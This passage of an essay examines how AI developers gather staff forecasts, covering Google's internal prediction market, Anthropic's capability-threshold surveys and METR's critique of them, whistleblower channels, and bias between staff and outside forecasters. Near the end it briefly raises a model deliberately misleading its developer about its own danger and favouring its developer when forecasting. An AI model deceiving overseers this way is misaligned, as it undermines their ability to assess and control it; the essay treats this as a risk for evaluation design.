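About six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's executives scrambled to respond. Schwarz writes that most employees who worked closely on language models, or had used LaMDA inside the company, were much less surprised than management. This is weak evidence of a reporting gap. Schwarz cites no record of what either group had expected, and people tend to remember events as more predictable than they were. He had also left Google in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so he was probably relying on what former colleagues told him. Engineers who knew that a chatbot could work this well may still not have expected so many people to want one.

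Schwarz blames the contest's questions, which asked about Gmail and LaMDA when executives would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would put language models into Outlook and how large OpenAI's next GPT model would be. The choice is unsurprising, since the people who helped him make it were leading the work on LaMDA. Staff could have filled the gap themselves, because anyone at Google could add a question to Gleangen and moderators would tidy up the wording, according to Astral Codex Ten. But employees who spoke to the blog around the end of 2021 had seen no sign that executives gave the market much attention, so staff had little reason to add questions.

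Better questions might have helped less than Schwarz suggests. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, so the organisers could not have settled a question about it. A good forecast of Microsoft's actions also would not show whether Google's staff are too hopeful about Google. The questions the contest did ask could have tested that, but Schwarz does not give the forecasts or the results, which would let outsiders see whether people building language models overestimate their own progress as much as traders on Google's first market did.

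Gleangen continued after the contest ended. Google assigned paid staff in its Behavioral Economics team to work on Gleangen soon after the contest began, and in August 2024 they were still trying to make it useful to senior managers.

Anthropic has also launched an internal market. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it at the Manifest forecasting conference in June 2024, and Asterisk reports that it has a "focus on decision-makers". This fits the advice Schwarz received at Google to treat managers as customers. That focus makes the forecasts more likely to be used, but it doesn't correct optimism that the traders share. There seems to be no later public account of what questions the market covers, whether its traders are anonymous, how accurate it has been or whether it still runs.

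### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

Anthropic's surveys are better documented. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. Until early 2026, one threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

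At first, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests. A model that failed at short tasks a junior researcher could do clearly could not replace one. But by late 2025 its models were passing most of these tests, so the results could no longer rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's opinions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, already lists an "internal model use survey" in its contents. The table shows three later surveys.

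| Model | Who answered | What Anthropic asked | First answers | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Could the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | None said yes, though two called it a near-complete replacement | Considered alongside test results and general impressions |
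| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 technical staff in more varied jobs | Is there a better than 50% chance that three months of improvements to its tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | The main evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 participants | Is it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, or could it become one with three months' work? | 1 said it already was, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | Less than the judgment of one senior officer |

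Participants in the first survey spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work and kept notes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the survey would help rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. The median estimate was twofold, a 100% improvement.

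Because its rule was stated in advance, this survey was more like a real test than the next one, which had no fixed threshold. But the rule was lax, since the survey would still have counted as evidence that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's whole job even if eight of the 18 respondents had said it could.

Choosing whom to ask is also hard. Heavy users know a model best, but Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.6 card that their work may be unusually easy to automate. It therefore added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, while acknowledging that someone who has hardly used a model cannot judge it well. The new group estimated a smaller productivity boost than earlier groups of heavy users had. Both the respondents and the question had changed, so the two sets of estimates cannot be used to measure how far the models had advanced.

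### The five who were asked again

In the Opus 4.6 survey, five people gave answers that counted against Anthropic's conclusion. Several of them had also given answers that seemed to contradict these, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, lowered their opinion of the model's abilities. In the card's summary of the results, Anthropic states that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could be made into a replacement within three months.

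METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, obtained the survey questions and some details of these conversations. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a risk report in which Anthropic relied on the same survey. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so METR thought it inaccurate to claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold. A fair summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR wrote its updated review assuming that Anthropic would correct the report.

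METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that anyone had faced strong pressure. It still warned that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. The follow-up also shows that the survey was not anonymous to its organisers, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the other two surveys were anonymous to theirs. Someone who had to explain a worrying answer may expect to have to do so again next time, while the 11 people who gave reassuring answers did not have to explain theirs.

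Checking only the people who say yes also skews the count downward, even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose three of the 16 believe that the model could do the job, and one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 2.4 of the three believers and 2.6 of the 13 doubters say yes, for a total of five. Checking those five removes the 2.6 mistaken doubters but misses the 0.6 believers who said no by mistake, so the corrected count is 2.4 instead of three.

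In this example the corrected count is much closer to the truth than the original five, so Anthropic had good reason to check. It would have done better to check some of the other 11 too. If all five really had misunderstood the question or not thought it through, nearly a third of the respondents gave answers they didn't mean, which is a reason to doubt the remaining answers.

### Wording and scale

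Like Prendergast's yes man, respondents to the survey could also see what answer the organisation expected. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a higher level of safeguards), and it began by explaining that the answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could nudge people towards understating what the model could do, though it classed the problem as minor.

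METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The most reassuring one was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 2% would give the same answer as 16 people who each put it at 45%. Estimates of 2% would support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but estimates of 45% would mean staff thought the model might well cross the threshold within three months. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model.

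METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the survey. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. METR was not fully independent, since it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it.

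No result would have bound the company, because the final decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that after all the reviews, the chief executive "decides whatever he wants".

### Which answer would an optimist give?

Optimism is harder to define here than for a project deadline, where it means expecting to finish on time. An employee who is proud of the model and owns shares in the company may be inclined to believe it can do a researcher's job, because that would be excellent commercial news. An employee who wants to release it quickly may prefer to believe it can't, because crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to write an analysis showing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had weakened the second motive by promising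 to write such an analysis for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm can inflate estimates of capability. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, several claims circulated that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it.

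Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on positive claims, so it was unlikely to find contributions that staff had underrated. It had done something similar with the five answers about Opus 4.6. Both times, it checked opinions that made a model look highly capable, and the check made the model look less capable. Those corrections may all have been right, but neither check would have revealed whether some employees had underestimated a model.

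### From the survey to one officer's judgment

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a new version of its policy with a different threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey question was still about entry-level staff. Anthropic suspected that the five people who gave worrying answers would lower their estimates if asked to clarify them, but this time it didn't ask them to.

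The company said that the answers were "consistent with" the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. In the post *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being a replacement, and he thought they did not.

Whether he is right depends on how staff would answer if a model could do the job. Suppose the five worrying answers count as yes, and 20% of staff would say yes even about a model that falls short. If 60% would say yes about a capable model, five out of 18 is about 34 times as likely when the model falls short as when it is capable, so the survey is strong evidence that it falls short. But people who see a model make strange mistakes every day may be slow to recognise that it can replace a colleague. If only 35% would say yes about a capable model, five out of 18 is about equally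 likely either way, and the survey provides almost no evidence. Nobody can measure how many staff would say yes about a capable model until a model has clearly become capable enough.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked with employees and observed their work. It called this judgment informed but "inherently difficult" to explain to outsiders. Staff opinion therefore influenced the decision largely through one person's impressions, without a form that protected employees or a record that anyone could later score. The officer may have learned more from these conversations than a survey of 18 people could show, including which employees had good reasons for their views.

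Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. That figure is a geometric mean, so it cannot be compared exactly with the threefold median in the rule for Opus 4.5, but it suggests that the model might have failed the old rule. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power, so faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor. It put the overall effect below twofold and estimated that staff would need a boost roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress. The argument is plausible, but if Anthropic had kept a limit fixed in advance, it would have had to explain why exceeding it was acceptable.

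Anthropic has judged some later models by comparing them with stronger ones. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation (Anthropic, 2026). The logic is sound, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the assessment of the weaker one.

### Checking the answers against what happened

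The survey question about Opus 4.6 concerned what Anthropic could build with the model within three months. After that time, the company could have asked whether anyone had turned it into a replacement for a junior researcher. But a negative answer would be informative only if someone had tried, and a developer with a newer model has little reason to spend months improving the tools around an old one. The Mythos Preview card mentions that respondents had lowered their estimates in the earlier follow-up, but not whether the original forecasts had proved right.

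Even with a clear outcome, the answers could not have been scored properly, because the form counted both a 45% forecast and a 2% forecast as "unlikely". If the model did not become a replacement, the first would get a Brier score of about 0.20 and the second 0.0004.

Anthropic had some evidence to compare with the answers. In staff use of Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed at but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This supports the majority who doubted that the model could do the job, although it doesn't show what the model might have achieved with better tools.

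Estimates of productivity are easier to check, at least in principle. Staff estimates of the boost from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. A company could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without the model and time them. METR has run randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers, and says the trials made it sceptical of self-reported productivity in surveys.

Anthropic could also turn its main question into a forecast that can be scored. It could collect a large set of week-long tasks of the kind it gives new researchers and tell staff that, in three months, the model will attempt ten chosen at random. Reviewers who do not know who did the work would judge the results. Before the draw, each employee would enter a probability that the model will complete at least seven. A model that can do half of such tasks would reach seven about 17% of the time, and one that can do 85%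 would reach it 95% of the time. The result would therefore usually distinguish a useful assistant from something close to a replacement. An outside custodian could hold the employees' names and send any follow-up questions to people chosen at random, regardless of their answers.

Asking one such question per model would take years to reveal a moderate bias. Asking separate questions about different kinds of work, such as training, infrastructure and safety testing, would build a record faster, though the results would be related because they all concern the same model.

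The forecast would still cover only part of the danger. METR noted that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. Staff could therefore misjudge whether a model is safe to release even if they correctly predict that it cannot replace their newest colleague.

### Reports of wrongdoing and signed letters

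California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to give certain staff who work on safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Staff can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must generally share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

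Unlike the surveys, this requires the company to respond to employees. But it collects reports only from people who have reached a conclusion. An engineer who thinks a release has an 8% chance of causing a serious incident, when the official estimate is 1%, may have seen no rule broken and may not be sure the danger is specific enough to report. A forecasting poll would still record her estimate.

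Silence is also hard to interpret. If three people out of 500 file a report, the other 497 may be satisfied, uninformed or afraid, so nobody can work out the average staff view from the reports. A poll includes everyone, even those who think the risk is low. But in a report, an employee can describe the fault they found and attach the evidence, which is far more useful than a forecast to whoever has to fix the problem.

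A signed letter is even less like a forecast. People who sign one, such as the July 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier", endorse someone else's wording and know that colleagues and employers can see their names. Two employees may both see a 10% chance of disaster but disagree about signing because only one thinks the proposed remedy would work, or because one can better afford to lose the job. The number of signatures therefore cannot be converted into a probability or scored for accuracy. A confidential poll of signers and non-signers could show whether they disagree about the size of the danger or only about how to respond to it.

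## Whether AI company staff and outsiders make the same errors

If nearly everyone at an AI developer gives a new safeguard a 90% chance of working, they may have seen it work, or they may all have accepted the same argument for it. Forecasts from outsiders can help distinguish these cases, but only if the outsiders do not make the same mistakes.

### Why staff might share an error

People who think an AI developer is making the world more dangerous are unlikely to apply for a job there, and employees who come to think so may resign. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns of a similar selection effect in surveys of AI researchers, which may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

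A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence that specialists expect more of their own field than outsiders do. It included 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for 38 questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. On four measures of AI progress, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI systems later achieved, and superforecasters assigned 9.7%.

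The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Better knowledge could explain their advantage on AI, but it is a less convincing explanation for their hydrogen forecasts.

Employees who own shares also gain financially if the company succeeds. In a study of Google's internal prediction market, traders were briefly more optimistic after the share price rose, but the study did not compare employees who owned many shares with those who owned few. Such a comparison could mislead anyway, because long-serving employees tend to own more shares and to know more. A developer could instead compare employees who have just become eligible to sell shares with colleagues who narrowly missed the cut-off date. If the two groups' forecasts were similar before that date and diverged afterwards, the chance to sell would be a likely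 cause.

There is better evidence that colleagues influence one another. Google employees placed bets similar to those of colleagues who sat near them, and Anthropic's staff shared claims about Mythos Preview's research achievements that turned out to be exaggerated. People who work on the same model also see the same test results, so a flaw in a test can mislead all of them.

### Worried employees and those who leave

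Staff also have reasons to be less hopeful than outsiders. They see failures first, and some choose safety work because they are worried. Some asked publicly for a slower pace in the employee letter of July 2026. Inside knowledge can also improve forecasts of what a company will do. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Google's second market several times gave a high probability to a pandemic policy long before the company adopted it. However, he built the market and does not say how often it was wrong.

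It is hard to tell whether people who worry more about AI risks know more about them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The 2024 version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, notes that participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates of them. Studying the risks may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have studied them more. The same doubt applies to a safety team that gives a higher risk estimate than the rest of its company.

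If the most worried employees leave, the average staff forecast falls. Suppose that 20 of a developer's 100 employees put the chance of a serious incident within a year at 40%, and the other 80 put it at 5%. The average is 12%. If ten of the worried employees leave and ten people who say 5% replace them, the average falls to 8.5%, although nobody has changed their mind and the danger is the same. The median is 5% before and after, so it would not reveal the worried group.

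A custodian could avoid this mistake by reporting how forecasts changed among people who answered both polls, which in this example would be zero change. The custodian could also ask people who leave to keep forecasting for a year, although their knowledge would go out of date. Departures can also raise the average, for instance if employees who find the company too cautious leave for a competitor.

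### Forecasts by affiliation

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts from industry, universities and policy organisations questions about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff were small and rarely statistically significant. Across all pairs of groups and all questions about the pace of progress, 32 of 408 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20.

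This is evidence that owning shares in an employer or feeling loyal to it does not cause a large bias on questions about AI progress, since most university economists do not work for an AI company. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a bias found only at those companies might not show in the industry average.

Most of the panel also disagreed with the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If those companies' employees think like the rest of the panel, they too disagree with their own chief executives' predictions, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

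*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating company staff. Its final sample includes 27 research and engineering staff drawn at random from organisations working on advanced AI, but most of the results combine them with 25 policy specialists as "AI experts". This group expects the US economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, compared with 3.5% for economists and 4.0% for superforecasters.

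Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. Among the AI experts, the middle half of answers for the chance of slow AI progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. If company staff and policy specialists each disagreed that much, a comparison of 27 people with 25 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if their averages were at least about 25 percentage points apart. A bias as large as that of Google's traders, who overpriced "on time" by 24 points, could therefore go undetected.

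The panel's published safety forecasts group all experts together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. If a developer's staff said 50%, they would look complacent compared with the superforecasters but alarmist compared with the public, so the result depends heavily on which outsiders a company asks.

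Outside panels can also be like-minded. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, then given them memos promoting some of those ideas before polling them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another unusual group, mostly people early in their AI careers. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Such a panel might correct a company's optimism or replace it with excessive pessimism.

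### Errors that run in different directions

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the best score an AI system would achieve in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% and did not expect 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

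A reader's comment on that post points out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still much too low, but a couple of problems made a large difference to the size of the error.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

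| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Best score on hard coding problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Longest task at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
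| Google projects finishing on time, 2005–2007 | Staff market | Overpriced by 24 points | Too hopeful |
| Major AI-driven harm by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% | Not yet known | Unknown |

Company staff were only a minority of these experts, so the capability results do not show whether employees would have done better. The evidence on schedules comes from employees but is older. Asterisk also reports that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page challenged Waymo to provide 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year. Five years later, Waymo was providing about 50 to 200 a week. But a founder's challenge is a goal rather than a forecast, and the same team had completed an earlier challenge three months early.

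Underestimating capabilities and overestimating how quickly projects will finish can do more harm together than either error would alone. Suppose staff expect a model to acquire a dangerous ability in 12 months and the safeguard against it to be ready in nine, leaving three months to spare. If the ability arrives after eight months and the safeguard takes 13, the company goes five months without the safeguard.

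A good record on short-term questions does not show whose long-term safety forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other global disasters.

### A test with three groups

A developer could test whether staff expose management's optimism or share it by putting the same questions to management, anonymous staff and an outside panel. Each group would answer before seeing the others' forecasts and before anyone knew the outcome. For example, the groups could forecast whether each of 50 safeguards will survive a month of attacks by an outside security team.

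Everyone should forecast the event itself rather than other people's opinions of it. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked panellists to predict which description of AI progress the average panellist would choose in 2030. It first presented the 23% average for "rapid" progress as an ordinary probability, then revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

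The table shows five possible results, with each group's average forecast and the share of safeguards that survive.

| Management | Staff | Outside panel | Safeguards that survive | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 60% | 60% | Staff had doubts that management's forecast left out |
| 90% | 87% | 62% | 60% | Staff shared management's optimism |
| 90% | 87% | 62% | 88% | Outsiders lacked information that staff had |
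| 90% | 60% | 86% | 60% | Staff knew about problems that outsiders could not see |
| 90% | 88% | 87% | 60% | All three groups made the same error |

The forecasts are identical in the second and third rows, so the company can tell who was right only from the outcomes. If outsiders disagree with staff, the company has a reason to run more tests before release, but it cannot yet conclude that its staff are too optimistic. In the fifth row, the outside panel gives no warning, perhaps because staff and outsiders relied on the same published research.

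Real results would probably be less tidy, with staff exposing part of management's error and repeating the rest. With 50 independent outcomes, an observed survival rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A sample that size is large enough to tell the first two rows apart, but too small to show whether staff were 5 points too hopeful.

### What outsiders cannot see

An AI developer may object that outsiders' forecasts are worth little because the outsiders have not seen its confidential tests, and the third row shows that this can be true. Public forecasters did beat the US intelligence community's market, but they had newspapers to rely on.

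The developer can measure how much the missing information matters by randomly assigning half the outside panel to see only public information and the other half to sign confidentiality agreements and read the same test results as staff. Suppose staff give the safeguards an 87% chance on average, outsiders with only public information say 62%, and outsiders who have read the files say 80%. The files account for about 18 of the 25 points between staff and the public-information group. The remaining 7 could come from wishful thinking, owning shares in the company, or practical experience that the files don't convey.

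If the outsiders who read the files estimate only 64%, the written evidence does not seem to justify the staff's confidence. Staff may still know something that nobody wrote down, so the custodian should ask them before the attacks begin.

If managers choose the files, or replace failed tests with a reassuring summary, the outsiders may become as optimistic as the company. The custodian should therefore select the files and include the raw results. Unlike Anthropic, which could have vetoed METR's review, the company should not be able to veto the panel's forecast.

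### AI systems as outside forecasters

An AI system can read thousands of pages of test results quickly and owns no shares, so it might serve as a cheap outside forecaster if its forecasts are accurate enough.

Early results from language models were poor. Pratt and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from the company's second internal prediction market. They asked it to forecast as of 1 August 2022, just after its training data ended, and gave it instructions based on strategies that help people forecast. It did not consistently beat Google's employees, and it tended to predict that events would not happen.

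That tendency can make a weak forecaster look good, because most of the events did not happen. Suppose 20 of 100 events occur. A model that answers 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.17, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Pratt and colleagues therefore also scored the events that happened separately from those that did not, then averaged the two results. On that measure the model would score 0.41, while answering 50% would still score 0.25. A developer should make the same check before trusting a model to forecast safety incidents, since most incidents on any list will not happen.

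By late 2025, AI systems had overtaken the general public on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting accuracy, but still trailed superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

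Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI forecasts better than humans. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems. It also questions claims that AI has matched superforecasters, because some researchers tested models on events that had already happened, and information about the outcomes may have leaked into the test. But *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (October 2026) cites work from the same year in which AI forecast geopolitical events better than humans did.

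That paper's own experiment is closer to what a developer would need. Language models read economists' plans for studies and forecast 3,068 effects reported in the 39 resulting papers. The forecasts were much more accurate than assuming that nothing would have an effect, or that each effect would equal the average in other papers. A developer could give a model the plan for a safety test and ask it to predict the result. However, economists have published far more studies than AI developers have published safety tests, so a model may forecast safety results less accurately.

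Forecasts about distant events are harder to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most ForecastBench questions with known answers are short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out. Schwarz, who has the opposite interest because he runs a company that works on AI forecasting, told Collier that the value of prediction markets is falling rapidly because people can get good forecasts directly from AI systems.

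A developer's own model is a poor choice for judging that developer, because the developer controls the model's training, its instructions and the records it reads. If the question is whether the model itself is dangerous, its answer could also be deliberately misleading.

One way to detect favouritism is to give the model the same safety record twice, once under its developer's name and once under a competitor's. If it gives the safeguard an 85% chance of working under its developer's name and 70% under the competitor's, it favours its developer by 15 points. Removing the names may not be enough, because the model might recognise its developer's documents from their style. Models from other developers provide a further check, but sending them confidential test results could reveal secrets to a competitor. The custodian could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

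AI systems could also spoil the comparison between staff and outsiders if both groups consult the same one. Suppose 500 staff members and a chatbot each make forecasts that typically miss by 20 points, and their errors are unrelated. If everyone averages their own estimate with the chatbot's, each person's typical error falls to 14 points, but the error of the group's average rises from less than 1 point to 10. If the outside panel does the same, the two groups will agree closely and both typically miss by about 10 points. The custodian should therefore collect everyone's first forecast before they consult an AI system, and record the system's own forecast separately.
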